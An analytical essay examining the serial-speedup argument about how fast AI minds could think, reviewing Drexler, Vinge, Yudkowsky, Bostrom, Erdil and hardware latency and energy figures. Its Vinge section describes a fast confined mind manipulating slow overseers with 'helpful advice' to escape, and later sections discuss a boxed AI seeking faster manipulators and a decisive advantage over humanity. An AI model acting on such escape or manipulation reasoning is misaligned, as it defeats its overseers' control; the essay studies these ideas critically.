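# The serial-speedup argument: whether faster hardware would compress years of research into days

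## The argument and the quantities in it

The serial-speedup argument concerns how quickly science and technology could advance once computers can think as well as people do. Electronic components work far faster than nerve cells, so a mind of ordinary human ability running on them might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person and get through years of research in days or hours. Writers on artificial intelligence have used the argument since the 1980s, mostly to support the view that superintelligence (a system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly everything), or at least a large jump in technology, would follow soon after the first human-level AI.

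In *On the potential of superfast minds*, the blogger Milan quotes a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom writes that a computer copy of a human brain running at ten thousand times human speed would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is sound, since four hours at ten thousand times human speed come to about four and a half years of thought. Whether the copy would produce a thesis in that time depends on several further claims.

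### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Hardware premise: electronic parts work far faster than neurons.
2. Speed premise: a human-level mind can run on such parts at a large multiple of human speed, at a bearable cost.
3. Returns premise: research output grows roughly in proportion to thinking time.
4. Inputs premise: the other things that research needs, such as experiments, data and manufactured equipment, do not hold the output back.

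Conclusion: once a human-level machine mind exists, years of research would take days or hours.

The hardware premise is the safest of these, but it establishes the least by itself. Bostrom's figures, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, are a peak of about 200 signals a second for a neuron and two billion cycles a second for a processor, a ratio of ten million. The advantage in thinking speed would be much smaller if one step of thought takes a great many switching operations in a row. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a machine needs a thousand operations in series to do the work of one neural signal, and they still arrive at a mind ten thousand times faster than a human one. They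 offer the figure as an illustration of what physics permits and expressly decline to predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. The speed premise is a stronger claim than theirs because it concerns minds that somebody could build and afford to run.

The returns premise and the inputs premise are easy to confuse, because a failure of either one leads to a lot of thinking and little progress. A mathematician who needs only paper might prove ten times as many theorems if she had ten times as long to work, or she might spend the extra years stuck on a problem that requires an idea she will never have. That is a doubt about returns, and more equipment would not settle it. A biologist may know exactly which experiment to do next and still have to wait three weeks for the cells to grow. She faces a bottleneck, an input that faster thinking does not speed up and that limits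 the whole project.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a related but more ambitious argument, the "speed explosion". In that scenario, fast minds design faster computers, move onto them, and finish the next design sooner, until a limit such as the time needed to build a machine stops the process. The serial-speedup argument does not depend on this feedback. It concerns what a mind could do at a single speed, set by the hardware available at the time.

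### The simplest case

Bostrom's fast mind is a whole brain emulation, which is generally the simplest case in classic versions of the argument. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, then building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, an emulation reproduces the internal chain of causes at some suitable level of detail, as well as the outward results, which are all that a simulation reproduces. By their definition, an emulation succeeds if its outward behaviour matches the original's, "possibly with a speed difference", and the serial-speedup argument is about emulations that run faster than the original.

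Using an emulation simplifies the argument by removing the question of how good the machine mind is. A faithful emulation of a competent chemist is a competent chemist. Its builders would not have to work out how a brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that the builders would need only a complete record of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which its state changes from one moment to the next. If a computer applies those rules faster, it produces the same thoughts sooner, with no other change to the mind required.

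This is a thought experiment. Sandberg and Bostrom call brain emulation "only a theoretical technology" and point out that even if a computer can in principle compute whatever a brain computes, the computation may still not be feasible. The emulation therefore illustrates what the speed premise means but gives no reason to think that the premise is true.

### Subjective time and calendar time

Calendar time is the time measured by a clock in the outside world. Subjective time is the amount of thinking done, measured by how long a person would need to do it. The term does not imply that the machine experiences anything. The speedup factor is subjective time divided by calendar time. In Sotala's example, a mind with a speedup factor of two does two seconds' worth of thinking every second.

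For an emulation, the speedup factor is exactly the number of simulated seconds per real second. Other kinds of AI have no internal clock, so one has to compare how long they take on a task with how long a person would take. The result depends on the task. A pocket calculator multiplies far faster than any person, but it can't do research at that rate.

Simple division gives the calendar time that different amounts of thought would take:

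| Speedup factor | A year of thought | A decade of thought | A millennium of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 1 year | 100 years |
| 365 | 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 8.8 hours | 36.5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 hours |

Turning years into days takes a speedup in the hundreds or low thousands (365 for a year in a day, about 1,100 for three years in a day), so the argument's conclusion does not depend on the striking numbers at the bottom. If an objection about heat, money or the number of steps in a thought cut a factor of a million down to a thousand, a year of thought would still take just under nine hours. An objection has to bring the factor down to the tens to seriously weaken the argument. Even at ten times human speed, a mind would do a decade's thinking every year. Sotala points out that much smaller differences also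 add up, since a mind that is only 10% faster gains more than a month a year on an equally skilled rival.

The table uses calendar years of 8,760 hours, whereas a person with an ordinary job works about 2,000 hours a year. A machine that never tired would therefore do more than four working years in each calendar year while thinking at human pace, and it would need a speedup of only about 83 to fit one working year into a day. This extra factor of four matters a good deal if the speedup is ten, but hardly at all if it is ten thousand. Bostrom lists freedom from fatigue among the advantages of digital minds, but it is a separate advantage from speed. An emulation would presumably get tired as its original did, though Sotala reports a suggestion by Carl Shulman that its operators could replace it with a copy saved when it was fresh.

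A speedup is always relative to something. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers minds living in a simulated world. If extra computing power accelerates the minds and their surroundings equally, he observes, the inhabitants would notice no change, except that the real world, if they could see it, would seem to slow down. If only the surroundings speed up, a mind receives more information for each action it takes and has less time to think about it. The serial-speedup argument concerns the remaining case, in which only the mind speeds up. Hutter treats this as equivalent to slowing the world around an unchanged mind. The mind has longer to reflect on each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gets fewer observations per hour of thought. He suspects that there is a limit to what extra reflection can extract from a fixed amount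 of information, though he considers this much less clear than the limit on how much information a mind of fixed computing power can use.

At ten thousand times human speed, a twelve-hour overnight experiment takes nearly fourteen subjective years. Bostrom describes a fast mind watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is too long for a fall of one metre, which takes a little under half a second, or about an hour and a quarter of subjective time. The speedup reduces the calendar time needed for thought but lengthens every laboratory delay in subjective time, and the inputs premise has to account for this.

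### Faster minds and more minds

Serial speedup means running one line of thought faster, so each step finishes sooner. The alternative is to run more lines of thought at once. Digital minds would be very good at this because a new copy needs only hardware, whereas Sotala notes that a human researcher takes two or three decades to raise and train. Both methods increase the total amount of thinking per calendar year, but they are not interchangeable. Estimates of how much total thinking a stock of computers could support do not show how fast any one mind would run.

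*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the three kinds of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence can do what a human intellect does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can manage intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice. The summary loosely compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones. The serial-speedup argument concerns only the first kind, in which the same work is done faster.

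The same post gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. In general, the fast mind can do ten people's jobs one after another and finish them all on time, but ten people cannot always divide one person's job among themselves. The post acknowledges that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could also vary its approach from one hour to the next.

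Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science that Sotala cites, puts a number on the difficulty of sharing. If a fraction *f* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest cannot, the job finishes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a research project can be divided among copies of a mind, a thousand copies would finish it 9.9 times as fast as one. No number of copies could make it ten times as fast, because the undivided tenth would still take as long as before. If the project consisted entirely of thinking, one mind running at a thousand times human speed would finish it a thousand times as fast. Sotala adds a qualification from the computer scientist John Gustafson that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems, in which the divisible part is usually what grows. A thousand copies might therefore be very good for investigating a thousand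 hypotheses, but they would be a poor way to finish a single long proof quickly.

Engineers distinguish between a machine's latency and its throughput. Latency is the delay before one step of a computation finishes, and throughput is the total work the machine completes per second across all its tasks. A ferry that takes 500 passengers across a bay in an hour has a far higher throughput than a speedboat that takes four people across in ten minutes, but the speedboat gets each passenger across sooner. Similarly, a data centre can serve many more users at once without shortening the wait for any of them.

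The serial depth of a train of thought is the number of steps that must happen one after another. The whole train takes at least its serial depth multiplied by the latency of a step. A chain of a million steps that take a microsecond each lasts a second, however many processors are available. Human brains manage with slow components because they do a great deal in parallel and keep the chains short. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second can involve hardly more than a hundred sequential steps. Sotala warns that recent gains in computing power have come increasingly from parallel processing, so a computer several orders of magnitude more powerful than a brain might be only modestly faster. The speed premise therefore depends much more on low latency along the entire chain than on raw computing power.

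### What would test each premise

The number of serial operations a thought requires links the hardware premise to the speed premise. The speed premise also depends on how fast existing systems do work that would take a person a known time, and on how much more it costs to run them faster. People can now measure both directly, at least for language models. The returns premise depends on how much a mind gains from extra time when its quality stays the same.

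Whether the inputs premise holds depends on the field. In laboratories and factories, it depends on which delays come from slow human decisions and which come from growing cells, curing materials and building machines. A fast mind might avoid some of the physical delays by reasoning further from existing data, so it also matters how far reasoning can go without new observations. AI research differs because its experiments are computations. They might speed up along with the researcher, or they might compete with the researcher for the same chips.

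## How the argument was stated from 1986 to 2025

The main statements of the argument nearly all imagine a mind running at ten thousand or a million times human speed, but they draw quite different conclusions from it. They also tend to run together three claims that need separate support:

- Possibility: physics permits a mind to think that fast.
- Timing: such a mind would come soon after the first human-level AI.
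- Impact: its arrival would transform technology almost at once.

An author can accept any one of these claims without the others. A fast mind might be possible in principle but take a century to build, or it might be built early and change very little outside its own computer.

### Drexler's engineer in a mug

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, is mainly about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecule-sized machines to build things atom by atom. In the fifth chapter, Drexler imagined a thinking machine about the size of a coffee mug that would work a million times faster than a brain and draw 15 megawatts of power. It would do a year of an engineer's work in ten seconds, using about a dollar's worth of electricity.

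The ten-second figure is right if the engineer works eight hours a day, every day of the year. That comes to 2,920 hours, and a millionth of it is 10.5 seconds. The one-dollar figure assumes cheap electricity, at 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, because fifteen megawatts for ten seconds is about 42 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the working year would cost about four dollars, still a tiny fraction of an engineer's salary. Running without a break, the block would complete about 8,600 working years a day.

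Fifteen megawatts is also a million times 15 watts, and a human brain uses roughly 15 to 20 watts. Drexler's machine therefore uses about as much energy per thought as a brain does, so the example needs no gain in efficiency over biology. Cooling the machine would be harder. Carrying 15 megawatts away from an object the size of a mug would take about 70 litres of water a second, even if the water warmed by 50 degrees. The dollar pays only for electricity. Nobody can estimate the price of the block itself, because nobody has built the assemblers that would make it.

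Drexler concluded that automated engineers of this kind would greatly speed up the race to develop new technology, though he discussed separately how long their experiments would take. Vinge (1993) reports in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Drexler expected superhuman intelligence in the near future and regarded it as a threat to the human status quo. But Drexler thought people could constrain such machines with rules or physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely.

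### Vinge's prisoner

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the speed of machine thought to argue that confining a machine would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own houses, with limited data access to the outside and masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" for the masters that happened to set them free. At that ratio, ten years of planning would take a little over five minutes of the masters' time.

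The mind in this example is an ordinary human one, and the conclusion is about security. The prisoner does no research, so objections about laboratories and materials do not apply. One weakness of the example is that the prisoner hears only five minutes of his masters' conversation in those ten years, and he waits almost four months for a reply that takes them ten seconds. He has plenty of time to plan but hardly any evidence about what persuades them, unless his limited data access includes a good library.

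Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 years for such a mind. Elsewhere in the essay he implied a shorter limit, writing that a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years. The fast mind would reach that point in a day or two. He reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds of better quality, and used the example of a speeded-up dog to suggest that speed alone would not produce one. Most speculation about superintelligence seemed to him to rely on the weak kind, but he preferred to base his own guesses about the future on the strong kind.

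The distinction between weak and strong superintelligence reappeared in 1998 in a *FAQ* on the subject that circulated on a mailing list for transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities. The *FAQ* describes a weak superintelligence as having only a thousand times more thoughts than a person in the same time, and perceiving the world as slowed down to match. It adds that the line between the two kinds may not be clear-cut. Bostrom later called the weak kind speed superintelligence.

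### Yudkowsky's accelerated brain

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the factor of a million in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He imagined a human brain sped up by that factor, which would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Drexler's mug runs at the same speed, but Drexler counts only the third of the year's hours that an engineer spends at work.

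Yudkowsky argues, from the energy that neurons use and the speed of their signals, that physics permits such a brain without shrinking it, cooling it or using exotic methods such as quantum computing. This supports only the claim that such a brain is possible. In the same chapter he argues that people are unlikely to copy a human brain into a computer before somebody builds an AI, because the copying would take far more computing power and probably better cognitive science. He compares it to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when building the aeroplane from scratch would be easier. He uses the accelerated brain to illustrate speed, not to predict what kind of mind will be built first.

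Yudkowsky then takes up an objection to the impact claim, that a fast mind can change the world only as quickly as its manipulators, or the human hands working for it, can move. He considers this a failure of imagination, since no law of nature requires physical operations to take seconds. He cites a 1992 analysis by Drexler of molecular manipulators that would make more than a million movements a second. He also asks readers to imagine human civilisation shut in a box, able to affect the outside only through an alien's very slow tentacles or through robot arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. He argues that people in that position would devote all their ingenuity to finding the shortest route to faster hands, and that once an AI had such hands, events would proceed at its pace. He sketches one possible route, using made-to-order proteins, that takes about a week.

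His impact claim therefore depends on the mind first getting fast manipulators. Until then, it has to rely on couriers and laboratories that run at human speed. If molecular manipulators prove impossible, or take decades of calendar time to develop however much thought goes into them, the 31-second year loses most of its claimed impact.

### Bostrom's thesis-writer

Bostrom's emulation runs at the same two speeds as the other minds. It writes a thesis in an afternoon at ten thousand times human speed, and does a millennium of work in a working day at a million times. That working day is about as long as a thousand of Yudkowsky's 31-second years. If anything, Bostrom's figures are cautious. At the lower speed, a book that takes a person ten hours to read would take the emulation 3.6 seconds. An afternoon would equal about twenty ordinary working years, so a doctoral student who never needed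 a break could finish a thesis in about an hour.

Bostrom describes what an emulation could do if it ran at a given speed. He does not say in the passage when anyone will build one or what would happen to technology afterwards. He measures output in "intellectual work", which suits a philosophy thesis better than one in cell biology, where experiments also take time.

Even his lightest example shows how often a fast mind would have to wait. In the passage Milan quotes, the emulation watches a friend's teacup fall and has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. It can nap without the outside world, and read the papers too if it already has copies, but to place the order it has to wait for a shop's website. If the site takes a tenth of a second to respond, the emulation experiences a wait of nearly seventeen minutes for each page. A five-page order would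 take longer than the cup takes to fall a metre.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's restatement

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the factor of ten thousand and tie it to hardware that existed in 2025. Their fast mind is an AI of no particular design. They write that physics permits geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, if not millions or billions of times faster, and that copy themselves, trade experiences and never sleep.

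Although the figure refers to existing hardware, it assumes circuits that hard-wire as much of the work as possible. Nobody has built such a computer for human-level thought, so the figure is of little use for estimating the speed of an AI in a 2025 data centre.

Their conclusion is more about power than research. They argue that an AI strongly superior to people on only one or two dimensions may have a decisive advantage, and that small advantages can compound very quickly. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated others through relatively small advantages in technology and planning, with no real difference in their brains. If that is right, a decisive advantage would hardly require a ten-thousandfold speedup, and a tenfold one might be enough. But the comparison is loose, because the conquistadors arrived with ships, steel and horses, and with diseases that did much of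 the killing, whereas a fast mind would first have to acquire its equipment.

### How soon the speed would arrive

The authors agree most about possibility and least about timing and impact:

| Author | Possibility | Timing | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | A million times human speed | Depends on assemblers | Much faster engineering |
| Vinge | Assumes a million times | Smarter minds soon after human-level ones | A runaway, driven mainly by smarter minds |
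| Yudkowsky | A million times | No date for the fast brain; sudden jumps in intelligence likely | Follows once the AI has fast manipulators |
| Bostrom | Assumes ten thousand and a million times | Left to another chapter | Not claimed in the passage |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Ten thousand times on existing transistors, far more in principle | Soon after human-level AI | Possibly a decisive advantage |

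Yudkowsky and Soares write that computers can generally perform a calculation much faster than people "not too long after" people work out how to make computers do the right sort of calculation at all. They mention pocket calculators, but multiplication is a short, exact procedure, and anybody who can do it on paper already knows every step. The first machine to do research at a human level might use a method that takes an enormous number of steps, in which case it would not automatically be faster than people.

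Vinge gives a reason to expect that the first artificial minds would have spare speed, although he applies it to smarter minds rather than faster ones. He expected software to be the harder problem, with many false starts, so that the hardware would be substantially more powerful than a brain by the time somebody got a mind to run on it. This assumes that people can estimate how much computing a brain does, and Vinge reports wide disagreement about that at a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines. A minority of the participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and most expected computers to match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge concedes that the singularity might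 never happen if they were right. He also mentions the reverse of the serial-speedup argument, a human-level mind that would be "literally slow" because its hardware was weak, but he calls this far-fetched.

In the 1990s it was natural to expect processors to keep getting much faster. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997–98) puts the doubling time of processor speed at eighteen months, or perhaps only twelve on the latest data. If speed doubled every twelve months, a mind that only kept pace with people in its first year would think about a thousand times faster a decade later, with no improvement to its software. However, as Sotala noted, later growth in computing power came increasingly from parallel processing.

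In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky draws a lesson from the first nuclear reactor. Physicists took years to learn how to build one, but when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started theirs in December 1942, events inside it moved at the speed of nuclear reactions, not physics research. He warns that judging how fast an AI will be by how slowly AI research has gone would similarly confuse the speed of the research with the speed of its product. The warning is fair, but the example also supports the other side, because a small fraction of the neutrons acted as a bottleneck. The number of neutrons in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky explains that it would have doubled every tenth of a second if all of them had come out at once, but fewer than one in a hundred came out several seconds late. That delay made the whole reaction about 1,200 times slower.

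Bostrom discusses the fast emulation separately from the question of how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent. The emulation appears in his chapter on the forms of superintelligence, and he takes up the question in the next chapter, which an online reading group covers in *Superintelligence 6*. He thinks superintelligence may perhaps follow human-level AI fairly soon.

"Speed" can mean how fast an AI thinks or how fast its abilities grow, and the two are easy to confuse. Sotala lists Vinge, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Chalmers among the writers who argue that AI, once generally intelligent, will surpass people in many domains at drastic speed. Their claim is about how quickly AI's abilities grow in calendar time. An AI could think at a human pace and still become much more capable every month, or think a million times faster than a person and never improve.

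### Whether technology would change at once

Vinge supports the impact claim with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, but people can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that machines running such simulations much faster still would bring a change as large as the one from animals to people. He expected developments once thought to be a million years away to arrive within the next century. He admits that he has only analogies for the first days and months after the singularity. The evolutionary analogy leaves out the advantage natural selection has in testing every design against the real world. A simulation, whether in the head or in a computer, is limited by its maker's knowledge of how the world works.

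The impact claim depends on a premise that Bostrom states in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book. He writes that human brain power is arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If so, faster thought would speed up nearly everything, but only until something else became the limit. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory that spends a tenth of its time waiting for results could work at most ten times faster, however quickly its scientists thought. Bostrom's premise could therefore be true today and still give little support to the claim of a ten-thousandfold speedup.

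In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought makes the milder prediction that AI able to meaningfully substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Thirty years of progress in three years would be a tenfold speedup, and in three months a 120-fold speedup. Neither requires any single mind to think faster than a human, because a great many AI researchers working at human pace could also supply the labour.

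## From the speed of transistors to the speed of thought

The hardware premise rests on two ratios. The first is of a processor's clock rate to a neuron's firing rate, which is ten million by Bostrom's figures. The second is of signal speeds. The brain's fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second. Light travels at 300 million metres per second, and signals in wires travel at more than half that speed, so electronic signals are 1.5 to 3 million times faster than the brain's.

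Hardly anybody disputes these figures, but people disagree about how much of the speed advantage remains by the time a machine has finished a thought. A clock tick does much less work than a spike (a single firing of a neuron). In one tick, a circuit might get partway through a multiplication, whereas a neuron that fires has just combined signals from roughly a thousand others. The comparison therefore needs a third number, the count of consecutive ticks needed to do the work of one spike.

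### A thousand operations for every spike

Yudkowsky and Soares set this number at a thousand to get their speedup of 10,000. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine that a pulse travelling along a nerve fibre changes strength through 999 interactions, each affecting the next, and that a computer has to work through them in order.

Only serial depth counts here, not the number of transistors. If each operation takes one tick, then

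speedup factor = clock rate / (firing rate × serial operations per spike).

If a machine ticks a billion times a second and a neuron spikes 100 times a second, the machine could spend about 27,000 sequential operations on each spike and still fit a year of thought into a day. The estimate of a thousand operations per spike could therefore be about 27 times too low and the machine would still reach that speed. At a million operations per spike, it would think ten times as fast as a person, and at ten million it would only keep pace.

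The estimate could also be wrong by more than that. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their thousand operations cover only passing on a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how much computing that takes, though they would be surprised if it required well over a thousand operations in sequence.

The number of clock ticks a circuit needs to simulate a neuron depends on how much of the neuron's biology matters. In the simplest model, a neuron multiplies each of its thousand inputs by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total is high enough. A circuit can do all the multiplications at once and then add the results in pairs, which takes ten rounds because each round halves the number left. That makes eleven arithmetic operations in a row. At about eight ticks each, they take fewer than a hundred ticks.

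A more detailed model calculates the voltage along the neuron's branches in steps of perhaps a fortieth of a millisecond, each depending on the one before, so it would need 400 steps between spikes ten milliseconds apart. If each step took as long as the entire simple calculation, the total would be about 35,000 ticks and the speedup about 280. Nobody knows which level of detail thinking requires, and an AI that does not copy the brain might need neither model.

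### Erdil's calculation

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil, a researcher at the AI research organisation Epoch, objected to this way of estimating thinking speed. Erdil instead worked out how long the chips that run language models take to do something useful.

His example is Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A language model's work is mostly matrix multiplication, which combines a list or table of numbers with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Because of these delays and the time needed to start each operation, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to keep most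 of the chip's arithmetic units busy takes at least 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 ticks.

A typical large model has around 100 layers, and Erdil counts at least two multiplications per layer that cannot start until the previous one has finished. So one pass through the model takes at least

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds.

Each pass produces one token, a unit of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. The model needs all the earlier tokens before it can start on the next, so it produces at most 50 a second, which Erdil describes as not too far from human reading speed.

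The model takes twenty milliseconds to produce a token, which is longer than the gap between spikes in a fast-firing neuron. This does not make the model slower than a brain, because a token represents far more work than a spike. But the chip's clock ticks 28 million times for every token, so we can't infer the model's speed from the clock speed.

Erdil concluded that throughput is a more sensible measure. He put the brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100, a newer GPU. A large model of the time needed 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so a brain's worth of computing could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He saw no meaningful sense in which the models of early 2024 thought faster than people. But he would accept that AIs' thinking had become faster in an important sense if all the world's AIs together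 did far more arithmetic than all its brains.

Erdil's latency calculation is a good objection to multiplying a person's speed by ten million. His conclusion about throughput is a separate matter, because throughput can grow without any one mind thinking faster. In the discussion below the post, Erdil agreed that AIs can think faster than people, but he expected any such advantage to come from throughput or better software. He added that designers can always gain speed by accepting worse output, for instance by using fewer layers. One reader also questioned his figure for the brain, since it measures the work needed to imitate neurons and another method might produce the same thoughts with much less.

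### How much of the delay is physics

The figure of 100 microseconds comes from running the chip efficiently. If all 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, each token would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model would produce about 1,100 a second, but only very small matrices multiply that quickly. Hardware has since gone well past 50 tokens a second. *Exstill* (2026) cites a chip from Taalas that has a small model built into its circuits and produces 17,000 tokens a second for one user.

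Memory is the main source of delay for a large model on ordinary chips. The weights do not fit next to the arithmetic units, so the chip has to read them in again for every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this limits the speed of a single stream of text to roughly the memory's bandwidth (the data it delivers per second) divided by the size of the weights. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so even the fastest memory of this type limits one device to a few tens of tokens a second.

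Real systems can fall well short of this ceiling for reasons that have little to do with physics. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 serving a single request used only 27% of its memory bandwidth, and attributes this to the time the main processor spends launching each small operation. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Efficient LLM Inference* that the arithmetic units would be at most 1% busy when a system serves very few users, so faster transistors in those units would make almost no difference.

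Dividing the weights among many chips reduces the reading time, but the chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, assumes that each message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond and finds that the delay grows with the square root of the number of chips. Beyond a certain number, adding more chips makes the model slower. Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, and an H100 chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second. For this model on H100s, Erdil's formula gives a minimum of about 4.2 milliseconds per token, or 240 tokens a second, using 26 chips. With 100 chips, the speed would fall to about 160 tokens a second.

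Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so in a machine a few metres across, nearly all of a microsecond's delay comes from switches and communication protocols, which engineers can improve. Davies and colleagues at Nvidia calculate that hardware can easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second for one user. They think reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or more parallel algorithms.

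Several readers of Erdil's post replied that a more specialised machine could avoid most of these delays. If every connection in a network had its own multiplier, no calculation would have to wait for weights to arrive. Multiplying two matrices also takes few sequential steps, because the number of rounds of addition grows only with the logarithm of their width. A reader who works on AI chips estimated that a network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has, and could run one to two million times faster than a brain. He did not expect anyone to build it, because slower machines that share their hardware earn more money from the same amount of silicon.

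In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a design in this spirit, with 16 chips that store a model's 120 billion weights in the pattern of their metal wires. The obvious way of doing this would require at least six billion dollars' worth of photomasks, the stencils used to print chips, but they estimate that their method cuts the total initial cost to 184 million. They calculate a speed of 249,960 tokens a second, totaled over many simultaneous conversations. The chips exist only as a layout, and changing the weights would mean printing new ones, at an estimated cost of 44 million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a similar drawback, that a brain with hard-wired rules would be unable to learn. This would be a serious handicap for a mind meant to do decades of research.

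In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell disputes Yudkowsky's claim that a skilled builder could make general intelligence with fewer total operations by running a billion of them in sequence every second. Cannell argues that a purely serial processor carries out one instruction per tick and wastes nearly all of its roughly 100 billion transistors, so in practice physics allows only parallel computation to be efficient. This is a strong argument against long serial chains as an efficient route to intelligence, but a much weaker one against the speed premise. The leading AI systems are, as Cannell notes, shallow and highly parallel, and enough hardware can finish a shallow calculation quickly.

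### The 2025 dispute over the book's passage

The argument resumed in 2025, when readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* read the estimate of a ten-thousandfold speedup in its first chapter. One critic wrote online that it was "utterly false" that AI thinking speeds would increase so drastically. He soon explained that he expected AIs to run quite a bit faster than people and objected only to inferring this from transistor speeds. He later withdrew that objection too, after another participant defended the passage using power density, the power a device uses per unit of volume.

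This defence treats clock rates and firing rates as rough signs of how hard a device is working. A processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If its working part is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, or 100,000 times the brain's figure of about 0.01. The same participant elsewhere put the ratio at about 10,000. On this view, engineers already run chips close to the physical limit, while biology keeps the brain far below it, so a chip that can do the brain's work at all should be able to do it much faster.

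The agreement with the book's number depends on what is counted in the processor's thickness. Including ten centimetres of cooling equipment would reduce the ratio from 100,000 to 1,000. The defence also assumes that a chip does as much thinking per joule as a brain. If a chip needs a hundred times more energy for the same thought, then with a hundred times more power it is no faster than the brain. The critic may have been right to withdraw, but power density is not independent evidence for a factor of ten thousand.

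Another participant thought he should have kept his position, arguing that a transistor operation does very little and a spike might take far more than a thousand of them, perhaps even billions. A billion operations per spike, done in series, would make the machine a hundred times slower than a brain. But the estimate counted the work at every synapse (the junction between neurons), and synapses work at the same time, so it bears on the machine's size rather than its speed.

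Another objection is based on a cluster of 7,000 neurons, all connected to one another. By this estimate, an H100 would need a millisecond, or about a million clock cycles, to calculate what the cluster does between one spike and the next. The neurons themselves take ten milliseconds, so the chip would still be ten times faster. The estimate is also too high, because it is based on multiplying two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices. Updating the neurons once means multiplying one such matrix by a vector, which takes a 7,000th of the arithmetic, although reading the matrix from memory would then take most of the time.

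Much of the disagreement came from the phrase "modern hardware". Many readers took it to mean the AI chips and language models of 2025, for which the claim is plainly wrong, rather than hard-wired circuits made from the same transistors.

### Energy, heat and distance

*Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* gives a figure of about 20 watts for the human cortex. At that rate, a machine as efficient as a brain and a million times faster would need 20 megawatts, a little more than Drexler's mug-sized engineer would need. A less efficient machine would need proportionally more. If an H100 does a brain's worth of computing on 700 watts, as Erdil's figures imply, it uses 35 times as much energy per thought as a brain does.

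| Speedup factor | Power at the brain's efficiency | Power at the H100's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | 7.3 kilowatts | 256 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 200 kilowatts | 7 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 20 megawatts | 700 megawatts |

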